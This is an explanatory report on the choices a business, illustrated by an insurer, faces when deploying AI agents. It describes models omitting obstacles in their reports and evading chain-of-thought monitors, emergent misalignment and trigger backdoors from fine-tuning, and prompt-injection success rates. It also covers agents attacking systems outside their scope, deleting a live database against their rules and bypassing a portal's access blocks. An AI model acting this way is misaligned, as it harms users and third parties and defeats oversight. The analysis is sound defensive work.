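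The public explanation did not include a pass mark, however, and the next release shows why a buyer would want one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its system card, the lab's report on the model's tests and known risks. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But it was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", which sounds much like the second reason for withholding GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged the weakness much milder this time, but a customer can't tell from these statements how much milder, and should not assume that a lab that withheld one model for a fault has removed that fault from the next.

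The same system card reports that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI had reported a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. Thezvi thinks OpenAI should expect this monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, although he accepts that it could still catch particular sabotage attempts for now. The evidence is too thin to say how fast that is happening, but a safeguard that works in one release may work less well in the next, even as the model improves in other ways.

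### Further training by the customer

A lab tests its model with its own prompts, tools and tasks. A correction added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The claims agent is a different setting from the lab's tests, and the insurer can change the model's behaviour there in several ways.

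Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, changes the model itself. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how far the effects can spread. They trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code without saying so. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or advice to people.

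The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. These included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

When the researchers trained the model on secure code instead, the effect did not appear, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Nor did it appear when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. What the model learned seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model that misbehaved when the prompt contained a particular trigger and otherwise seemed normal, so it would have passed a routine check that did not include the trigger.

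The 20 per cent is not an estimate of how often a fine-tuned business model will go wrong, because the researchers chose the eight questions, the training data were bad by design, and the effect was weaker in other models they tried. Newer models may also respond differently. Still, the experiment shows that training on a narrow task can change behaviour on other tasks, which a buyer might not expect. Suppose our insurer fine-tunes its agent on ten years of letters from its claims department, some of which misled customers. Nobody has shown that this would make the agent generally dishonest, but the insurer would be unwise to test it only on claims letters, or to rely on the lab's system card, which describes the model before the extra training.

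Developers can also apply a safeguard before training, by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI examined this method in open-weight protein models and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against later fine-tuning. An insurer has no use for a protein model, but the same general point applies to other models. If a safeguard depends on what a model learned, further training may weaken it.

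### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

The insurer can expose the model to a new risk even without changing it. The insurer's agent reads claim forms, emails and photographs from strangers, so it is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which the hidden instructions come from that material rather than from the agent's user.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to measure how often such attacks succeed. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. To count as a success, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and give no sign in its final message to the user that anything was wrong.

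Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used business tools, the type most like a claims agent, did worst overall, with a rate of 4.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for coding agents.

The choice of model therefore matters a lot, and the customer inherits the protection that comes with it. The researchers found only a weak correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, which was not statistically significant, and they think a lab's training methods matter more. Labs can also improve resistance from one model to the next. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

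Even the lowest rate leaves a business exposed to repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The headline figures also count an attack as successful only if the agent conceals what it did, so they exclude cases where it pays a fraudulent claim and then mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16 per cent of attempts, and its final message also met the conditions for success in about half of those cases.

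But other features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in a real deployment. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger submitting a claim form would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as rates for real deployments. The models date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off.

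The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model in the competition. The models seem to share a weakness, which probably comes from the way labs train them to follow instructions. Switching supplier would therefore reduce the insurer's risk but not remove it. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that deployers need defences in the surrounding system, such as limits on what an agent can do and a separation between untrusted text and the commands that control the agent.

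### Astra outside its scope

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has attacked it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before the model's public release, in a simulated cybersecurity assignment that touched no live systems. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block this kind of activity, but the model kept the behaviour OpenAI had trained into it.

A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on simulated targets outside the assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI then narrowed the assignment to a list of local systems and declared everything else off limits, Astra still occasionally completed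 an attack on targets elsewhere.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A business whose software answers an agent's questions with a stock phrase to keep work moving overnight might be giving permission without knowing it.

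OpenAI's own test had ranked the same two models in the opposite order to AISI's. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and measured how often a model tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Based on this and other results, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

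Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had worked hard on the failure it already knew about, and Astra may have learned to avoid that failure more thoroughly than similar ones. This is a guess, but it fits AISI's remark that finding failures which earlier models never showed "remains an urgent and open technical question". The disagreement is more informative to a buyer than either number, because a model's measured tendency to stay within its authority in one set-up did not predict its behaviour in another, and the insurer's set-up differs from both.

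AISI gives two reasons for caution about its figures. Astra may have detected signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to stop this behaviour, so 29.2 per cent is the rate without them, not the rate a customer would see.

The behaviour is harder to dismiss as an effect of simulation because, in an earlier cyber test that AISI ran with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another lab. The cyber classifiers were off in that test too.

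### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. Their best-known example is a phishing email, whose text may be indistinguishable from ordinary marketing and whose harmful part may be a link added later. To avoid ever helping a criminal, a model would have to refuse to write any such email, which would make it useless to honest businesses. They conclude that the main defences, such as filters that scan incoming mail, belong outside the model, where more of the context is available.

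The argument applies even more clearly to the harms that worry an insurer. A letter saying "We are unable to pay this claim" may be correct or a wrongful refusal, and only the claim file shows which. The experiments above also support the argument, since changing a model's training, the text it read or its surroundings changed how safely it behaved.

A defender of the labs' approach can reply that some safeguards work whatever the customer does. If OpenAI doesn't release a model, no customer can deploy it badly. If OpenAI uses a filter outside the model to block the creation of cyberattacks, a customer's careless prompt doesn't disable it. For a capability like Astra's, this argument seems right. A few misuses could do enormous damage, the lab is in a better position than its customers to prevent them, and it would be reckless to leave prevention to thousands of companies.

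The two positions are closer than they appear. The safeguards that hold up best, such as filters, access tiers and decisions not to release, belong to the service through which the lab offers the model rather than to the model itself. When OpenAI lets a defender of critical infrastructure do what it forbids an anonymous user to do, it takes account of who is asking, a judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model cannot make alone. OpenAI now says that system-level controls become more important as a model moves from training into wider use. The two sides still disagree about how to divide effort between the model and everything around it, and the answer depends on the harm in question.

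The table applies this to the insurer.

| Safeguard | Does it survive the customer's changes? | Would it help with a wrongly refused claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision not to release a model | Yes | Only if the fault that the lab found would have affected claims |
| Restricted access to cyber functions | Yes, as long as the lab or host controls access | No |
| Filters outside the model | Mostly, where the lab or host runs them | No, because they look for severe misuse |
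| Monitoring for unauthorised actions | Partly, since some models can evade it in tests | Rarely, because a refusal may be within the agent's authority |
| Trained refusals and respect for limits | Not reliably, given the results on fine-tuning and hidden instructions | A little, if the agent admits that it is unsure |

Monitoring for unauthorised actions comes closest to addressing both the lab's concerns and the insurer's. But a monitor can only compare what an agent does with what someone has authorised. If the insurer's instructions say that the agent may settle "straightforward" claims, neither OpenAI nor its monitors can determine whether the agent was authorised to pay £9,000 for a flooded kitchen.

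## Which decisions are left to the deploying business?

The insurer has to turn "straightforward" into a rule that its payment system can apply, such as a limit of £500. This is one of nine decisions that a business makes when it deploys a frontier model. The lab helps with most of them, but in each case it lacks a fact that the decision depends on.

| Decision | What the lab supplies | What the lab does not know |
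|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI for the task | Published tests of the model's abilities and weaknesses | How well the business does the task now |
| Which data the system sees | Terms on storing and reviewing data | Which records the task needs |
| What it may do without approval | Training to respect limits | Which actions the business cannot undo |
| Whether to modify the model | Tests of the unmodified model, and sometimes a fine-tuning service | What the business's own examples contain |
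| What error rate is acceptable | Average scores on general tests | What a mistake costs the business and the person affected |
| Who reviews the outputs | A model that can explain its answers in writing | Which staff have the skill and the time |
| How affected people learn of the system and appeal | A model that can draft the letter | Who those people are |
| What the business logs | At most a partial, temporary record | What a later dispute will be about |
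| What happens when the system stops | Possibly another model to switch to | How long the work can wait |

### Whether to use an agent, and what it may see

Official advice on the first decision is cautious. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on adopting agents, written with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend that organisations never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Our insurer's agent reads medical reports and can refuse people money they need, so it fails both conditions.

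An insurer that followed this advice could still use AI for parts of the work. The association of American state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2026) records a speaker distinguishing three types of AI: predictive AI, which scores or flags things; generative AI, which creates new material; and systems that take action. In a claims department, a predictive model might flag a complicated claim, a generative one might draft a letter about it, and an agent might send the letter and order the payment. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software to insurers, points out that the risks accumulate, because an agent can also score a claim wrongly or write something false.

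To choose among these, the insurer has to know how well its staff perform today. If they wrongly refuse 1,000 claims a month, an agent that wrongly refuses 800 is an improvement, but if they wrongly refuse 300, the same agent is much worse. The lab doesn't know this figure because it has never seen the insurer's claim files. Many insurers may not know it either, and they would need to measure it before they could judge any agent.

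The business's choice of which data an agent can read partly determines what an attacker could steal. To handle a claim about a flooded kitchen, an insurer's agent needs the policy, the claim form and the photographs, but not the medical report from the customer's injury claim three years ago. If the insurer gives the agent access to the whole customer file because that is easier to set up, instructions hidden in a claim form could make the agent disclose all of it. The lab's and host's terms govern what happens to data after those companies receive it, but the terms can't remove a record that the insurer didn't need to send.

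Passwords and access tokens are data too. An agent that can read a file containing a token can do whatever the token allows.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what followed.

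The agent found a mismatched login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Within nine seconds the live database on that volume was gone, and its backups seemed to be gone too.

Euronews (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. When customers arrived to collect cars that Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware confirmed that Railway later recovered the missing data.

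PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane says Railway didn't warn of this and offered no way to limit a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

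These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes work only in certain places, such as one project or environment. Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do. Without the second limit, a token for managing domains in the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, but Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He emphasizes the agent's later written admission that it had broken the rules. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion itself shows that the rules did not stop it. In a similar incident in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit had reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025).

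Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask more often, but it had no way of knowing that a token in an unrelated file gave access to the whole account, or that the rental counters depended on one particular volume. The shared commitments don't cover how a customer sets up its access tokens. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as the deployer in this incident. By that classification, PocketOS made the decision about permissions, though without realising it.

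Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The study began with 7,246 public incident reports, of which 344 concerned companies, according to the Russian news site RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Cyera recorded actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 where an agent deleted data. It estimates that requiring a human to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. Cyera sells security products for this problem, and public reports can't show how often agents go wrong, but the PocketOS case fits its estimate well.

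Confirmation helps only if people understand what they are confirming. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that in September 2026 Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had earlier chosen "Always" on a permission prompt and thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta promised to make the prompt clearer.

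Our insurer might sensibly let the agent request missing documents and pay claims up to £500 by itself, but have it pass larger claims to a person. The payment system should enforce the limit, since an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. The insurer would also want a daily cap on total payments, because 200 fraudulent claims of £500 cost as much as one of £100,000. The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete claim records.

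### Anthropic's own shop

Anthropic has made several of these decisions as a deployer of its own model. In 2025 it worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, all Anthropic staff, over Slack.

Staff immediately tried to make the AI shopkeeper misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so the lab's safeguards against dangerous requests held up. But it ran the shop badly. Anthropic reports that it sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to people who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.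 It also announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

A model can refuse dangerous requests and still be bad at the job. Anthropic knows Claude better than any customer does, but it found this out only by having Claude run a shop.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and compare suppliers in a web browser. Anthropic still gave it no means of paying, so that a person would check every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

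The models, tools and instructions all changed, and the staff had grown tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But Anthropic got these results without training a model specially for shopkeeping. Since fine-tuning can have side effects, our insurer should probably try better tools and procedures first.

The improvement was also mostly limited to customers acting in good faith. One employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and the agent was ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters use the system, they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). An insurer that tried an agent only with friendly testers would learn little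 about how it handles dishonest claimants.

Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco in March 2026 with Claude in charge and a starting balance of $100,000. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) reports that $61,186 was left after five months. New shops often lose money under human managers too, but Andon's chief executive said Claude's decisions had contributed to the losses.

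### How many wrongful refusals are acceptable?

All figures in this example are invented. The insurer receives 40,000 claims a month. Its agent refuses 6,000 of them, and 800 of those refusals are wrong.

In this result, wrongful refusals make up 2 per cent of claims but more than 13 per cent of refusal letters. A supplier could quote the first figure, which sounds better. The insurer has to decide which figure it cares about and how serious the errors are, since wrongly refusing 800 claims of £40,000 does more harm than wrongly refusing 800 claims of £40.

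If employees review every refusal and spend six minutes on each, the work takes 600 hours a month, or about four full-time jobs. If they catch 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals, they correct 640, and 160 people with valid claims are still refused.

The insurer can save money by reviewing only some refusals. If it picks them at random, the number of wrongful refusals that remain is 800 × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate):

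| Share of refusals reviewed | Hours a month | Remaining if reviewers catch 50% | Remaining if they catch 80% | Remaining if they catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| A quarter | 150 | 700 | 640 | 610 |
| Half | 300 | 600 | 480 | 420 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 160 | 40 |

The lab can meet every shared commitment no matter how many people with valid claims the insurer turns away. It can test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, publish its safety framework, hire its auditor and convene its board committee while the insurer wrongly refuses 800 people a month. The lab would be equally compliant if the insurer cut that number to 40. The lab does influence the starting number, since a more capable model might wrongly refuse only 400 people. But none of the commitments requires the lab to make that improvement, and the insurer would still have to decide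 how much to review.

At a catch rate of 80 per cent, the insurer spends about 56 minutes of staff time for each wrongful refusal it corrects. With random selection, this figure is the same for the first file as for the last, so there is no natural stopping point. An insurer that stops at half has decided that the remaining corrections aren't worth 56 minutes each. Claimants would disagree with that decision, and other reasonable people could too.

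The business can do better by choosing which files to review. Suppose it ranks refusals by how doubtful they look, and the top half contains 640 of the 800 errors. Reviewing that half at the 80 per cent catch rate leaves 288 wrongful refusals instead of 480, for the same 300 hours. But if the ranking relies on the agent's own confidence, a confident misreading of a policy would never reach a reviewer.

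The catch rate is hard to know. If the agent has misread an exclusion, a reviewer who opens the policy may notice, but the agent's summary will present the misreading as fact. Six minutes may be enough time only to read the summary. If a proper check takes twelve minutes, the full review needs 1,200 hours. The insurer can measure the catch rate by mixing in wrongful refusals it has already identified and counting how many the reviewers find. Without such a test, reviewers who found 640 errors could easily believe they had found them all.

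Reviewers also overturn some correct refusals. If they overturned 2 per cent of the 5,200, the insurer would pay 104 claims it did not owe. They would also miss every invalid claim the agent approved, because they look only at refusals.

A second AI system might cost less than four employees, but it can miss the same problems as the first. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent an AI manager. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Neither agent identified the problem with the onion contract. Anthropic notes that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. The insurer would probably benefit most from a reviewing agent that ran on a different model, though different models can share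 weaknesses too.

The agent still influences decisions even when a human signs each one. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), life insurers' representatives asked regulators to limit a new tool for examining insurers' AI so that it excluded algorithms that don't decide by themselves. The regulators declined because such systems still influence the people who do decide. The table supports their reasoning, since at a catch rate of 50 per cent, half of the agent's wrongful refusals stand even after a person has looked at every one.

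### Appeals, records and stoppages

An appeal is the last chance to correct the 160 wrongful refusals that get past a full review at the 80 per cent catch rate. If a quarter of those claimants appeal and all of them win, 120 people still go without money the insurer owes them. The wording of the refusal letter affects how many appeal. "Your claim does not meet the terms of your policy" gives a claimant nothing to dispute. If the letter says "we refused this claim because the leak began before 1 March", she can reply with a plumber's invoice from 4 March. The letter should also tell her that an AI system was involved and how to reach a person who can change the decision. The lab can't do any of this because it has no dealings with her and usually doesn't know she exists.

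If 100 of the 160 affected claimants live in one district, the insurer may also have a discrimination problem that its overall error rate doesn't show. It can find out only if it records where claimants live and compares error rates across districts.

For each refusal, the insurer would want to keep the documents the agent read, the version of the model and its instructions, the tools it used, the reviewer's decision and the letter. It can't count on the cloud host's copies, because a claimant may complain long after the host has deleted them. These records will contain medical and financial details, so the insurer also has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

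Andon's shop shows why an independent record matters. In August 2026, Claude dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs announced this as the first time an AI boss had fired someone. But according to The Indian Express, citing *Time* magazine, the logs showed that Claude had first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a human manager asked it to consider whether the job was "really the right fit". Andon's chief executive agreed that this was a leading question. Without the logs, people would have misunderstood who made the decision. Claude's own memory would not have reliably replaced them, since Claude had already lost the staff handbook it wrote.

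The insurer also needs a plan for when the agent stops, whether because of a fault, a decision by the lab or an order from its own management. With 20 working days in a month, 2,000 claims arrive each day. If an employee needs 20 minutes to handle one by hand, a day's claims take about 667 hours, more than the entire monthly review of refusals. The insurer can't keep that many staff on standby for an outage, so it has to decide in advance which claims go first. For example, a family that needs a hotel that night should come before a customer with a cracked phone. PocketOS's customers rebuilt some of their bookings from separate copies held by payment and email services. An insurer should likewise keep a copy of its claim files where the agent can't alter it.

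### Comparing the list with supervisors' questions

Insurance supervisors offer a good test of whether the list of nine decisions is complete. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues report in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that the NAIC ran a pilot of its examination tool from March to September 2026. The tool was still a draft then, and regulators planned to consider a final version at their autumn meeting.

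According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators want to know an AI system's purpose, its data sources, and how the insurer validated it and monitors its performance. They also look at documentation, human oversight, and whether the insurer can audit and explain an outcome. These topics all fit in the list, but two others, risk classification and change history, fit less well.

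A risk classification covers all of an insurer's AI systems, so that those that could do the most harm get the most attention. Monitaur describes an approach from the insurance rating agency AM Best that scores systems on how much a mistake would cost and how independently the system acts. An agent that pays claims scores high on both and would need the full list of decisions, while a research assistant for underwriters scores low on both and might need only a few.

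Regulators' interest in change histories points to a larger gap in the list, which is written as if the business makes each decision only once. The insurer will edit its instructions, connect new tools and receive new versions of the model. An edit that makes refusal letters friendlier might also make the agent approve more claims. So the insurer needs to make a tenth decision, about which changes require it to test the system and go through the list again.

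The six cyber agencies treat the subject as a security matter. Their guidance concentrates on systems in which several agents work together, each with its own tools, permissions and memory, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It also covers risks from components, integrations and downstream use, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*. This points to an eleventh decision, the choice of supplier. A business that buys a finished product may thereby settle half of the other decisions.

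The agencies also tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage that the AI company TinyFish quotes. If the insurer followed this advice, it would first decide what happens when the agent fails, then estimate how much money the agent might save.

### Could someone else decide for small firms?

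A small firm may reasonably object that it can't make eleven decisions of this kind, since it may have no security specialist and nobody who understands how an access token works. PocketOS made a serious mistake about permissions even though it had engineers, one of the best models on the market and written safety rules, and most small insurers would know less than PocketOS did.

The objection is strong for some decisions and weak for others. An insurer with 1 per cent of our insurer's business would receive 400 claims a month and refuse 60, 8 of them wrongly. A claims manager who knows the policies could review all 60 refusals in six hours, and would probably do it well.

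Measuring the error rate is much harder for the small insurer. If its wrongful refusals rose from 8 to 12 in a month, it could not tell whether the model had become worse or the rise was due to chance. The same proportional rise at the large insurer, from 800 to 1,200, would be too large to attribute to chance. An integrator that sold claims software to a hundred small insurers could combine their figures, if they agreed to share them, and notice the change at once. It could also test new model versions on past claims before any customer received them.

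Safer defaults could help most with permissions. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced that anyone who deletes a volume through its API now has 48 hours to undo it, a protection its website already offered. This one change by the host protected every customer, including those who had never thought about the problem.

Railway could have made the change sooner. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer describes losing a database through the same command on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. That was correct, but customers rarely read all the documentation, and an agent may not either.

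Labs can also set cautious defaults. In September 2026, Anthropic published free code for building shopping agents, which it describes in *Building Commerce Agents with Claude*. CNA's *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers ahead of holiday shopping season* reports that the agents can recommend products and fill a shopping basket but do not complete purchases. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* adds that the code includes no checkout, which leaves payment to retailers and their partners. A small shop that uses the code unchanged therefore starts with an agent that can't make payments for its customers.

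Banerjee (2026), in *Running the Claude Commerce Agent on WooCommerce*, introduces a version of the code for WooCommerce, software that many small online shops use, and warns that it is for experimentation and not officially maintained. A shop that relied on it would have to find and fix faults itself, which small firms tend to do badly.

Integrators also have reasons to choose convenient defaults over safe ones. They sell products that save labour, and every request for approval reduces that saving. A claims vendor might ship its product with a £2,000 payment limit because a £200 limit makes the demonstration look slow. Even a careful vendor doesn't know whether a particular insurer can absorb a £2,000 mistake, or how many wrongful refusals its managers would be willing to defend. According to the NAIC, insurers that use AI remain responsible for complying with insurance law, so a small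 insurer that keeps the vendor's limit is as responsible for it as if it had set the limit itself.

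## What is a business told when a model fails, changes or is withdrawn?

A business that is responsible for its agent's mistakes needs to know when the underlying model has failed elsewhere, changed or been withdrawn. The seven companies in America's AI Deployer Council, including JPMorgan Chase and Pfizer, complain that they are often the last to hear. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that labs have to report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses using the models, which are "still mitigating the risk on the other side". He also worries that a lab might use a "kill switch" to shut down a model abruptly after a safety incident, creating new risks for companies that have built it into critical systems.

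In its open letter, the council argues that building AI is different from "deploying it in people's everyday lives". Neither the published passages nor Bailey's remarks specify which incidents a lab should report to its customers, or how soon. Those details matter because even the duty to tell regulators is narrower than Bailey's complaint suggests.

### Who hears about an incident

No US federal law clearly requires a lab to report that an agent has broken out of its test environment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Several states and the EU do have reporting laws, and federal agencies have added voluntary practices.

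| Rule | Who hears | About what | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State authorities | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | State authorities | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
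| US federal practices, October 2026 | Three federal agencies | Incidents and near-misses in which an agent escapes control | No legal deadline, because the practices are voluntary |

Bailey is right that none of these rules requires labs to send reports to customers. But the state laws define a critical safety incident so narrowly that, in Fischer and Presta's view, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. Customers would therefore have received very few reports even if a law had required labs to copy them to customers.

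The European definition of a serious incident is also disputed. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, which arguably leaves out the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

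*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US government became more active in October 2026. The White House's AI task force said that labs must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. A day later, CISA, the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, NIST, published the voluntary practices in the table, which cover the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

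These practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the lab is affected. The agencies exclude actions directed by an attacker, for example through prompt injection. If instructions hidden in a claim form made our insurer's agent leak a medical report, that would be a cybersecurity incident instead. The distinction helps researchers who study why models misbehave, but an insurer would want to hear about both kinds of incident.

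Labs' own promises also favour governments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports with officials before publishing them. The document makes no similar promise to business customers.

Customers have stronger rights to be told when their own data leak. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires an EU insurer's contracts for technology that supports critical functions to set notice periods and oblige the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service. Neither law clearly obliges a lab to tell an insurer that a model the insurer rents attacked a third party during a test.

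To learn that a model has failed, changed or been withdrawn, a customer depends on its contract and on what the lab chooses to publish. In *United States*, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. A large bank may be able to negotiate a notice clause, but a small insurer that buys a finished claims product would have to ask its vendor, and the lab may not have told the vendor either.

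### The Medicare portal

The longest well-documented delay of 2026 affected an organisation that was not acting as a customer. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending during the company's internal training and evaluation. It bypassed the access blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the agent had reached any individual's information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

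Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, where someone saw the message the next day. The email was sent 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

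OpenAI had sent the email to a public mailbox. Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that the company accepted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

A notice clause in a customer contract might not have covered Services Australia, because the agency was the model's victim rather than its user. The same could happen to any organisation with a website. An agent being tested at one lab could break into our insurer's claims portal even if the insurer rented its own model from another lab or used no AI.

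A short deadline for telling victims would have made a difference here. If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of logging the incident, the agency would have known by 15 August. But such a deadline does little when the lab doesn't notice the problem. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it only in late September. Anthropic told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew, so the remedy would be better monitoring.

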